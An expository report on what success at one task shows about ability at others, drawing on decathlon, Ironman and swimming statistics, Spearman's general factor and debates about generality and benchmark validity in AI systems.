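# Specialised skill and general capability: what success at one task shows about others, in athletes, minds and machines

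## The running and swimming comparison, and the inference it questions

People have long asked in sport and psychology how far success at one task is evidence of ability at others, and since the 1950s they have asked the same about machines. Someone who hears that a neighbour once won a county 100 metres can fairly guess that the neighbour was young, healthy and decent at the long jump, but not that the neighbour could swim two lengths of a pool. Most people see this limit at once with athletes but less easily with computers. When a program beats the world chess champion or does well on a law school entrance exam, many observers conclude that it must be clever in general.

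In this report, a *task* is a defined activity with a way of scoring it, such as the 100 metres or a game of chess. *Skill* is how well a person or system performs one task. An *ability* is a capacity, such as stamina, that supports skill at many tasks, including some the person or system has not yet encountered. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks a system can do or learn to do.

The inference in question is that a system that performs one task superbly must be generally capable. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that when people hear that a robot or an AI system has done something, they credit it with the general competence they would expect of a person who did the same thing. His earlier essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), describes a program of the time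 that could correctly caption a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby, would notice if somebody had cut up the picture and pasted the limbs in the wrong places, and knows roughly where to hold the baby's bottle. The program could do none of this. Later systems can do much of it, so the example no longer describes current AI, but it still illustrates the mistake, because the caption was correct and observers wrongly assumed the program had the other abilities too.

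People make a similar leap about the progress of a whole field. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls that admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 each a step towards something much larger. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this habit the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart, an engineer, likened it to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the Moon. But GPT-3 did turn out to be an early member of a family of models that now does a very wide range of work, which should give critics some pause. Whether a success is a step towards generality depends on how the system achieved it, which a score does not show.

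### Aeroplanes and physical fitness

Comparisons with racing go back to the beginnings of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The messages are typed so that physical differences don't affect the result. Turing thought it would be unfair to mark a machine down for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

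An aeroplane would easily beat any runner in a race, but nobody would take that as a sign that it could climb a ladder. Turing used the race to make a narrower point, that a test of thinking should leave out differences that have no bearing on thought. He also wanted the test to be broad. His sample questions ask for a sonnet, an addition and a chess move, and an interrogator who can switch between such tasks at will can test a wider range of abilities than any single event could.

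Turing also warned against the opposite mistake. He observed that people have seen thousands of machines, each "designed for a very limited purpose" and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that all machines must be like that. But a digital computer with enough storage and speed can do the work of many different machines, given the right program. This generality belongs to the hardware, so a computer running a chess program still only plays chess.

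Nearly seventy years later, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, applied the sporting comparison to people in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He imagines measuring physical fitness as psychologists measure intelligence, with a varied set of tests including a 100-metre run, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. The results would fall into clusters, some perhaps due to a shared ability such as lung capacity. Chollet also expects all the results to correlate, so that a statistician could summarise much of the pattern with a single dimension, called a *general factor*. In human mental tests, psychologists call this factor g. The psychologist James Flynn made a similar comparison, using a decathlon.

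On Chollet's view, the fast runner probably swims better than average. He says people "should intuitively expect" this but offers no measurements.

Chollet does not think the correlation, if it exists, makes human bodies general in any absolute sense. Even a very fit person would not survive long on Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. On Earth, though, the body can do much that it did not evolve to do. In Chollet's deliberate caricature, it evolved for running on the savanna, yet it can climb Everest and play basketball. He thinks the same is true of minds. People can learn the piano and linear algebra, which their distant ancestors had no use for, but they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points almost at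 a glance, but when experimenters asked for the longest route, people did worse than a crude rule that always picks the farthest point.

Chollet also notes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, since a test that everybody fails would be pointless. The general factor that emerges from these tests therefore describes how people differ from one another on human tasks. It cannot measure how wide the human range is, just as a decathlon cannot show how athletes would perform on Venus.

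### Why chess skill means more in a person

"No one is born knowing chess," Chollet writes, and he uses this fact to explain why the inference works for people. A strong player had to spend years learning the game with the same abilities she uses to learn everything else, so her rating is indirect evidence of those abilities. It is good evidence because every strong human player learned the game in broadly the same way.

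In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities that psychologists had found people use in chess: search, planning, perception, memory and several sorts of learning. Researchers supposed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Chollet replies that chess does not require them, even though humans use them to play it. Deep Blue's builders learned how to make a machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the machine nor that knowledge carried over to anything beyond similar board games.

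Chollet says that engineers in such cases "buy" skill, either with built-in knowledge or with data. An engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program has made something that solves that type reliably, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. To illustrate buying skill with data, Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with the right responses and, when a new situation comes up, retrieves the closest match. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better than when it started at handling situations unlike its examples.

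In 2019 Chollet thought the neural networks of the day were not far from that filing system, and he published a set of abstract puzzles, called ARC, that he meant to be hard to solve through task-specific training or programming. His argument has held up better than his judgement of the networks. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a set of new ARC puzzles. To find out how such models did it, her group gave o3, two other models and some people a simpler set of puzzles of the same type, and asked for the underlying rule as well as the answer. When the models answered correctly, they stated the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people.

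Psychologists have a term for what is in doubt here. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems, needs evidence of this just as an exam does, and evidence from human test-takers will not do. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the use of human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would read a zero as the death of the robot. They also state the condition formally. A standard model of a test-taker's score on item *i* is

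*Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the hidden ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly the item responds to it, *αᵢ* is a fixed offset and *εᵢ* is noise. *Measurement invariance* holds when test-takers with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of scores whichever group they come from. Without it, comparing scores between the groups is unsound. Chess makes the point easily enough. If *λ* for a chess problem is large among people and close to zero among chess programs, then the same correct solution is evidence of ability in a person and of almost nothing in a program.

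The inference from success at one task to ability at others is weaker for some machines than for others. It has very little support for a *specialist*, meaning a system that its makers built or trained for one task or a narrow group of tasks. A *generalist*, which its makers intend for many tasks, is harder to judge. If it picked up chess while learning a great deal else, its skill at chess is better evidence of other abilities than Deep Blue's was, but only experiments can show how much better.

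Failure at a task can be as hard to interpret as success. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman performance at some tasks with errors that few humans would make. Uneven performance across tasks that people would expect to be similarly hard is called *jaggedness*. They argue that a high IQ score does not establish that a machine has broad capacities, because IQ tests track wider capacity at best "in one species". An absurd blunder does not refute broad capacities either, just as a dolphin would be wrong to think people stupid because they cannot echolocate. The test itself can also cause a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her.

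### The falcon and the whale

Chollet's comparison assumes that minds are general in the way that bodies are. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example that counts against this in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their book about the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Either would die attempting the other's feat. Humans can do neither unaided, but they have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in vessels they designed, although evolution never selected their ancestors for flight or deep diving.

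If human generality comes from that, bodies are a poor model of minds. A runner who cannot swim has reached a limit of her body, but she can still build a boat to cross the water.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference lies in how something learns, and give the example of two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may well be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth will do better on all the others, and she has a head start if she needs to avoid the rush hour or lay out the streets of a different town. They advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows.

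Yudkowsky had already put a version of this to Chollet, who had written in an earlier essay that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers that the problem of being human is far more general than that of being an octopus, and that this is why humans have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky concedes that the Moon is not very foreign, because reasoning from past experience still works there, and that a human mind would be useless in a universe without such regularities.

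The two sides agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that generality comes in degrees, that humans cannot learn to match the best chess programs, and that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Chollet calls the human range remarkable and thinks machines might one day exceed it. They disagree about how much the aeroplane proves. Aircraft took many people generations to develop, and Chollet holds that collaboration and tools add to human generality only incrementally. That is a fair objection to treating an aircraft that outflies a falcon as the achievement of a single mind. But whales have lived together for millions of years without building submarines, and something about human minds has to account for the difference. On this point, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have the stronger argument.

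Their argument does not justify inferring general capability from success at a single task, and they do not use it that way. They point out that Deep Blue could not even play draughts.

Researchers disagree about whether human intelligence should be called "general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported that in December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues have since answered Hassabis in a paper quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, arguing that people feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots.

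### Correlation, transfer and trade-off

People arguing about runners and swimmers, or about machines, often treat three separate questions as one. In an invented example that separates them, a school times four pupils over a 100-metre run and a 50-metre swim in September. It then gives them ten weeks of extra running practice, without changing their swimming practice, and times them again in December.

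| Pupil | Run, September | Swim, September | Run, December | Swim, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 13.0 s | 34 s | 12.5 s | 34 s |
| Bo | 14.0 s | 38 s | 13.5 s | 38 s |
| Cem | 15.0 s | 41 s | 14.5 s | 41 s |
| Dot | 16.0 s | 45 s | 15.5 s | 45 s |

The order in the pool is the same as the order on the track, so a teacher who knew only the running times could guess the swimming times quite well. This is *correlation across a population*, the tendency of those who do well at one task to do well at another.

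By December, after ten weeks of running practice, everybody in this school ran half a second faster, but nobody swam any faster. *Transfer* is a change in skill at one task that comes from training on another, and here it was zero. It would have been negative if the running practice had made the pupils slower in the water. Something put Ada ahead in both events, perhaps her age or a very active childhood, but the running practice did not give the pupils more of it.

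A pupil may have to give up some of one skill to gain another. In January Ada decides to become a sprinter and spends her weekly pool session on the track instead. By spring she runs the 100 metres in 12.0 seconds, but her time for the 50-metre swim has slowed by two seconds to 36. This is a *trade-off*, a link through which gaining skill at one task reduces skill at another. Her swimming slowed because she has limited hours in a week, not because running itself harmed it. She is still the fastest swimmer of the four, so anyone who looked only at the rankings would miss the trade-off.

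AI systems can show the same combination. Models that do well on a programming benchmark may also do well on a mathematics benchmark because their makers spent more money on everything. That correlation would not show that training a given model on code raises its mathematics score, or that a company can tune a model for code without making it worse at something else. Nor can a correlation among general-purpose models, or among schoolchildren, be used to predict what a chess engine can do, because engineers built the engine differently and for a single purpose.

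## What athletes' results show about running, swimming and all-round ability

The four pupils on the track and in the pool were fictional. For real results of the same kind, researchers have often used the decathlon, a two-day competition in which every athlete does the same ten running, jumping and throwing events. Officials convert each result into points and add up the points.

In 2002 the biologist Raoul Van Damme and three colleagues analysed the results of 600 world-class decathletes. At first they found that, in every pair of events, athletes who did well at one tended to do well at the other. Physiologists had expected many trade-offs. Muscle fibres that produce a lot of power tire quickly, so legs suited to the 100 metres should be poorly suited to the 1,500 metres. A heavy upper body should help with the shot put but hinder the high jump.

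The team suspected that some decathletes were better than others at everything, and that this hid the trade-offs. Before comparing two events, they therefore arranged the athletes by average performance in the other eight, as team member Robbie Wilson explained in HealthDay's *The Ten-Sport Trade-Off*. After this correction, good sprinters still did well in the long jump, the 400 metres and the hurdles, but they and good shot-putters did relatively badly over 1,500 metres. Wilson said that the trade-off occurs "within each individual", but the study could not show that, because it compared different people, and a sprinter who is slow over 1,500 metres may never have been any faster at that distance.

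Van Damme's team also found that athletes with one outstanding event tended to do worse overall, and concluded that excellence in one task reduces performance in the others. In *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005) examined the 92 decathletes who had competed at five Olympic Games and reported that success takes a uniform and fairly high standard in all ten events. This is closer to Van Damme's finding than it may seem, because if athletes with one outstanding event tend to finish lower, those who finish higher must tend to be more even across events.

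The best all-round athletes need not be equally good at every event. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, fitted a statistical model to 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes and estimated each athlete's underlying skill in each event. Ashton Eaton, who set the decathlon world record twice, ranked at the very top of the group in the 100 metres but only at the 40th percentile in the shot put. In the 1,500 metres, the five highest scorers ranged from the 35th percentile to the 67th, so some of the best all-round athletes are about average for decathletes at that distance. They are also far behind the specialists. World-record performances in all ten events would be worth 12,676 points, while the highest score in the data, which run to 2022, was a little over 9,100.

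### How overall quality can hide a trade-off

Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Detecting Performance Trade-offs Using Multivariate Mixed Models*, give an everyday example of what Van Damme's team suspected. A person makes more mistakes when writing faster, but among a few hundred scientists writing conference abstracts, the quickest may well make the fewest mistakes, because some are much better writers than others.

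A small model shows how this works. Suppose that an athlete's results in two events, scored so that higher is better, are

*event 1 = a₁Q + b₁M + noise*

*event 2 = a₂Q + b₂M + noise*

where *Q* is overall quality, such as how well the athlete has trained, and *M* is a bodily trait that helps in one event and hurts in the other, such as the share of fast muscle fibres in the legs. If *Q* and *M* vary independently, and the noise in one event has nothing to do with the noise in the other, the covariance of the two results is

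*a₁a₂Var(Q) + b₁b₂Var(M)*

The covariance measures how much the two results rise and fall together, and *Var*, the variance, measures how much athletes differ. Suppose quality helps both events equally (*a₁ = a₂ = 1*) and the trait helps the first event as much as it hurts the second (*b₁ = 0.7*, *b₂ = −0.7*), with *Var(M) = 1*. In a group of very mixed quality (*Var(Q) = 1*), the covariance is 1 − 0.49 = +0.51. In a more uniform group (*Var(Q) = 0.25*), it is 0.25 − 0.49 = −0.24.

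In both groups, an athlete who gained a unit of *M* would improve by 0.7 in the first event and get worse by 0.7 in the second. So results in two events can be positively correlated across a population even when every athlete in it faces a strict trade-off between them.

Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, use a model of this kind but object to how other researchers have used it. They agree that researchers should try to remove differences in training, diet or illness. But a bodily trait that helps in both events has exactly the same effect on the results. Shorter heels, for instance, improve both sprinting and endurance. If heels are the reason good sprinters are also good over longer distances, the positive correlation reflects how human bodies work, and a researcher who subtracts it removes what she wanted to find out. Results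 alone do not show which kind of cause produced them. The two kinds may also occur together, because the coaches with the best programmes recruit the most gifted athletes.

Walker and Caddigan also found that a general factor can appear in data simulated without one. In their simulation of ten events, one bodily trait affected the first five events, another affected the other five, and training had a small effect on six of the ten. They calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the results that captures the most variation between athletes. All ten weights had the same sign, as if a single quality affected every event.

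Other animals show this pattern too. Biologists testing cod in 2000 remarked that some of the fish were "good athletes" and others bad ones. Walker and Caddigan say this describes the pattern usefully but does not explain it.

### Corrections that can create a trade-off

For their own test, Walker and Caddigan collected the personal bests of 611 male decathletes at American colleges. A correlation ranges from −1, where one result always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. All 45 pairs of events had positive correlations, from 0.20 for the shot put and the 1,500 metres to 0.84 for the shot put and the discus.

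They then examined and rejected four methods researchers had used to look for trade-offs behind such figures. The simplest is to keep only the top performers. Van Damme's team did this with the 133 athletes who had scored more than 8,000 points, and found a correlation of −0.21 between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres. But an athlete with a weak sprint can only get past 8,000 points by doing well in other events. So within the group, weakness in one event goes with strength in others, even if the events are unrelated.

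Another method is to calculate the first principal component, subtract its contribution from every result and correlate what is left. The component is made from those same results, so the subtraction removes too much. In simulations where Walker and Caddigan knew the right answer, these correlations were too low by 0.11 on average. *Partial correlation*, which compares two events while holding the other eight fixed, gave correlations that were too high by 0.10 on average, and often much further off. When the first principal component has only positive weights, every later one must have weights of both signs. Opposite weights for two events are therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although some researchers have interpreted them that way.

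Walker and Caddigan preferred a correction that the geneticist Sewell Wright devised in 1932 to remove the effect of general size from measurements of animals' bodies. It had almost no bias in their simulations. For some pairs of events, the choice of method decides whether there appears to be a trade-off at all:

| Pair of events | Uncorrected | Other eight events held fixed | First component subtracted | Wright's correction |
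|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot put and discus | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 100 m and long jump | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 400 m and 1,500 m | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 m and discus | 0.41 | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| 100 m and 1,500 m | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.07 |

With Wright's correction, most of the correlations were smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The correlation of −0.07 between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres might be zero, given its margin of error. If it is real, a bodily change that cut a college athlete's 1,500 metres time by 42.7 seconds, enough to move him from the middle of the field into the top 2.5 per cent, would slow his 100 metres by 0.064 seconds. Walker and Caddigan warn readers not to cite even these figures as evidence of trade-offs, because the correction removes the effects of everything that contributes to the first component, including any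 bodily causes.

The correlation between the same two events varies widely between groups of athletes. It was 0.46 in a pilot study of Brazilian national-level decathletes, *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance* (2025), and 0.23 among the American students. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues used, which include only athletes who had reached 6,400 points at least four times, it was 0.10. Above 8,000 points it was negative. The model predicts a decline like this as groups become more uniform in quality, but selecting athletes by total score would also produce one, even without any trade-off. Because this selection also makes the groups more uniform, the two explanations are very hard to separate.

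Nguyen and colleagues found that a faster 100 metres went with a slower 1,500 metres once they held age and results in the events in between fixed. This is not surprising, because those events include the 400 metres, and of two athletes who run it in the same time, the better sprinter presumably has less stamina. The researchers caution that such associations need not be causal, and that athletes who excel at only one or two events rarely appear in data like theirs.

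Negative correlations occasionally appear without any correction. *Structural Analysis of Women's Heptathlon*, a study of the seven-event competition, reports a correlation of −0.35 between the javelin and the 800 metres. Most of the other correlations it describes were positive, including 0.61 between the sprint hurdles and the 200 metres.

### Following the same athlete over time

Using several competitions by each athlete is a better way to look for trade-offs. Careau and Wilson (2017), in *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, analysed 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons by 1,369 elite athletes. Their statistical model separates lasting differences between athletes from changes within an athlete's career. After allowing for age, experience and wind, they found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running when they compared athletes. These athletes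 were all elite all-rounders, though, so the problem of selection remains.

They also found a trade-off between throwing and running that develops as athletes age. *Performance and Health in Combined Events* (2025), a review of research on these competitions, reports that throwing results in Careau and Wilson's data improve with age while running and jumping results decline. Similarly, in Nguyen and colleagues' model, shot-put distances increase steadily through a career, while 400-metre times are best in the early twenties.

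This comparison follows the same people, so differences in quality between athletes cannot explain the result. But one skill may rise while another falls without either causing the other. Garland, Downs and Ives, in *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, use "trade-off" only for cases where one trait *cannot* increase without a decrease in another, which is a stronger claim than that it *does not*. A decathlete may throw farther at 30 than at 20 because he has practised for ten more years, and run more slowly because he is older, so giving up the discus would not necessarily make him faster.

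### Ironman times and the arithmetic of a fixed total

The decathlon has no swimming, but an Ironman triathlon has a 3.8-kilometre swim, a 180-kilometre bicycle ride and a 42.2-kilometre run, one straight after another. Calsbeek and Careau (2019), in *Survival of the Fastest*, compiled 149,291 results by 110,134 athletes from 86 of these races. The field is much more mixed than in the decathlon studies, from professionals who finish in under nine hours to amateurs who take almost 17.

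Calsbeek and Careau first pooled the results by finishing time, starting with the fastest finishers and adding slower ones an hour at a time. As the pool widened, the correlations between swimming, cycling and running became more and more positive, so in the full field good runners tend to be good swimmers.

They then sorted the athletes into one-hour bands by finishing time. Within most bands, however, the better runners tended to be worse swimmers and cyclists, and these negative correlations were stronger in the slower bands. The fastest band had no such pattern. There was no clear trade-off between swimming and cycling.

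Calsbeek and Careau explain this by comparing athletes to shoppers. Most people who buy an expensive house cannot also afford an expensive car, but the very rich can buy both. On this account, the fittest athletes can ride hard and still have energy for the run, while less-trained athletes who overdo it on the bicycle struggle later. Outside's *Triathlon Training Is All About Trade-offs* describes a similar trade-off in training, where an amateur with a job who works on her weakest discipline will lose some ability in the others.

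This may be true, but the bands are poor evidence for it. If two athletes finish in the same total time and one swims five minutes faster, she must be five minutes slower over the bicycle and run combined, whatever her muscles are like. Garland and colleagues generated three unrelated sets of random numbers in a spreadsheet and converted them into shares of a total. The conversion alone made the shares negatively correlated. When three parts vary equally and their sum is fixed, every pair has a correlation of exactly −0.5.

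In an Ironman the three parts do not vary equally, so the arithmetic affects them differently. Write *S*, *B* and *R* for the times in the swim, on the bicycle and in the run, and ignore the few minutes spent changing between them. If the total is the same for everybody, *S + B* varies exactly as much as *R* does, which means that

*Var(S) + Var(B) + 2Cov(S, B) = Var(R)*

and similar equations hold for the other two pairs. Suppose that the typical spread (the standard deviation) is 8 minutes for the swim, 15 for the ride and 18 for the run. These figures are invented. The variances are then 64, 225 and 324, so *Cov(S, B)* is (324 − 64 − 225) / 2 = 17.5, and dividing by 8 × 15 gives a correlation of +0.15. The table compares the results for all three pairs with what Calsbeek and Careau found among men when they divided each race into tenths by finishing time. Their figures are covariances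 between athletes, on times that they had standardised, so the scale is roughly the same.

| Pair | Invented example, fixed total | Fastest tenth | Sixth tenth | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim and bicycle | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Swim and run | −0.57 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| Bicycle and run | −0.90 | +0.02 | −0.69 | −0.40 |

The example contains no assumptions about bodies or training, yet it comes close to the pattern in the sixth tenth, including the lack of a trade-off between swimming and cycling. Finishing times are usually more spread out among the fastest and slowest athletes than in the middle of the field, so totals vary more within the fastest and slowest tenths. The arithmetic therefore has a weaker effect in those tenths, and the negative figures there are indeed closer to zero.

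They shrink much more among the fastest athletes, and this difference is the best remaining evidence for the idea about houses and cars. It could also arise if the fastest tenth is especially spread out, with a few professionals far ahead of the good amateurs. Calsbeek and Careau acknowledge that selecting athletes by finishing time causes statistical problems. They also tried grouping athletes by age category, which does not hold the total constant, and every correlation was positive. They think each category still varies enough in quality to hide the trade-offs. That is possible, but the data would look the same if the negative correlations came mostly from sorting athletes by finishing time.

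*Performance trade-offs in elite swimmers* has the same weakness. It covers 252 men and women who reached the semi-finals or finals of the 200-metre individual medley at the Olympics or world championships, a race with 50 metres each of butterfly, backstroke, breaststroke and freestyle. Better backstroke swimmers tended to be worse at breaststroke, with correlations of −0.26 among men and −0.45 among women. But swimmers at that level finish in similar times. If the times for the four strokes varied equally and always added up to the same total, the correlations between pairs of strokes would average −0.33, though single pairs could be well above or below that.

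### Build and technique

There are still good physical reasons to expect the best runners and the best swimmers to be different people. A runner carries her whole weight at every step, while water supports most of a swimmer's. According to Outside's article, broad shoulders and short legs help in swimming but are a handicap in cycling and running. Calsbeek and Careau considered whether elite swimmers' shoulders and body mass would also increase air resistance on a bicycle. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because swimming and cycling performance correlated positively over a wide range of finishing times. By the arithmetic above, however, a positive correlation within a band of finishing times is weak evidence either way.

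Garland and colleagues call this kind of link a functional conflict, in which a feature that improves one performance makes another worse. They distinguish it from an allocation constraint, in which two activities compete for a limited supply, such as time or energy. Ada's swimming slowed because of an allocation constraint, since her extra sprint training took up hours she had spent in the pool. An allocation constraint only matters when the supply is fully used. An athlete with two free evenings a week could take up swimming without running any less, but the free time would not remove a functional conflict caused by the length of her legs.

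Chollet's guess that fast runners swim better than average therefore holds among Ironman finishers as a whole. But all of them had learned to swim and had trained for a race that begins with a 3.8-kilometre swim. Their results don't show how well a sprinter would swim if he had never had a lesson, and strong legs and lungs will not keep him afloat if he doesn't know how to breathe between strokes.

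From the 1950s, Franklin Henry, an American researcher in physical education, developed the importance of such learned technique into a general theory that motor skills are mostly specific to the task. He proposed that people have a very large number of separate motor abilities and that each task draws on its own set of them. Results in two tasks should then correlate only as far as the sets overlap, and Henry expected little overlap even between tasks that look alike.

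The correlations among college decathletes are much too high for a strict version of this, though general fitness and good coaching could raise all of them without any overlap in technique. Some details do fit Henry's view. The high jump and the pole vault both involve getting over a bar, yet in Walker and Caddigan's data the high jump correlated less with the pole vault (0.46) than with the shot put (0.60), presumably because a vaulter has to master the pole. In *Estimation of factors contributing to level differences in Japanese university decathlon athletes*, Ashino, Ikuta and Kida (2023) needed five factors to summarise student decathletes' results. Running endurance and running speed were separate factors, as were throws that use a turn and throws in a straight line.

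Henry's hypothesis also implies that practising one skill should do little to improve another. Competition results cannot test this, because athletes and their coaches decide what to practise, and the keenest athletes probably practise everything more. To test it, researchers would have to assign the practice, as the school did with its ten weeks of running, and then measure a skill that nobody had practised.

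## Mental tests and training studies in people

In 1901 two American psychologists assigned practice in mental skills in this way and found that practising one skill did little to improve others. Three years later the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations that seemed to suggest the opposite.

Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in four school subjects, in music, and in a test of how small a difference in pitch they could hear. These are the correlations he found:

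| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All of the correlations were positive. A good ear for pitch even correlated more strongly with success in Classics than with success in music. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the *positive manifold*, in many populations and with very different tests.

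To extract a general factor from such a table, a psychologist assumes that each score has two parts:

*scoreᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ*

Here *g* is common to all the tests, *sᵢ* is specific to test *i*, and *λᵢ*, the test's *loading*, is how strongly it depends on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated and everything is on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The psychologist looks for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. For Spearman's pupils they are about 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. French and mathematics should then correlate at 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66, and the observed correlation is 0.67. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in pupils' scores on it that *g* accounts for, and the average across the six tests is 63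 per cent.

That is a little high. In people, the first principal component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same method to language models. Moderate correlations are enough to produce such a figure. If ten tests all correlated at 0.5, the component would capture (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 per cent. The remaining variance is specific to single tests or groups of similar tests, or is due to chance. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more with reading comprehension than with mental rotation of shapes, so most psychologists now place several broad abilities between *g* and the individual tests.

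Spearman devised a correction for errors of measurement, which weaken correlations. He checked it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives 1.00, the correct value, because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to children at a village school, the correlation between general intelligence and general keenness of the senses also came to about 1. He concluded that mental tasks of different kinds correlate because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Much of the argument since then has been about whether there is one such function or a group of them.

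### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one underlying capacity that every test draws on. Spearman later called it mental energy, and more recent candidates include mental processing speed, working memory and brain size. Many of these are related to test scores, but psychologists have not agreed that any of them is the single cause.

Godfrey Thomson showed with dice that a group of functions could explain the correlations between tests as well as a general factor could. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he invented ten tests and made the score on each the total of a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. For instance, two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five dice in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and his students threw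 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. Spearman's own check, which should give 1 when a general factor is present, gave 1.04 for these scores, and a stricter version gave 1.01.

Thomson had carefully chosen the arrangement of dice, and many of the correlations it produced were close to zero, unlike those between real mental tests. But he wanted to show only that Spearman's calculations could not be used to distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones, and he warned readers against concluding that general ability did not exist.

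In his later work Thomson suggested that the mind contains many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. If one test draws on a fraction *p₁* of the bonds and another on *p₂*, their expected correlation is √(*p₁p₂*). A single general factor with loadings of √*p₁* and √*p₂* gives the same correlation. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that if any bond can help with any test, the bonds are just general ability divided into pieces. This is a good objection to the later theory, but it does not apply to Thomson's earlier dice model, because no die in it counted towards every test.

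A third explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), call this *mutualism* and borrow their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit one another. Their main simulation has 16 abilities. When growth stops, each has reached the level

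*xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (the sum of the other fifteen abilities)*

where *Kᵢ* is the level it would have reached alone. The values of *K* differ from person to person, and a person's *K* for one ability is unrelated to her *K* for any other. Solving the 16 equations together gives

*xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen K) / 1.05*

The same sum now appears in every ability, so they all correlate at about 0.51. When van der Maas and colleagues ran the simulation with 1,000 imaginary people, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. They got practically the same result from a second simulation, in which the abilities did not interact but the values of *K* were correlated from the start, as they would be if people differed in one capacity. In the mutualism model, two people can have the same general score for different reasons, one because of a good memory and the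 other because of a gift for language.

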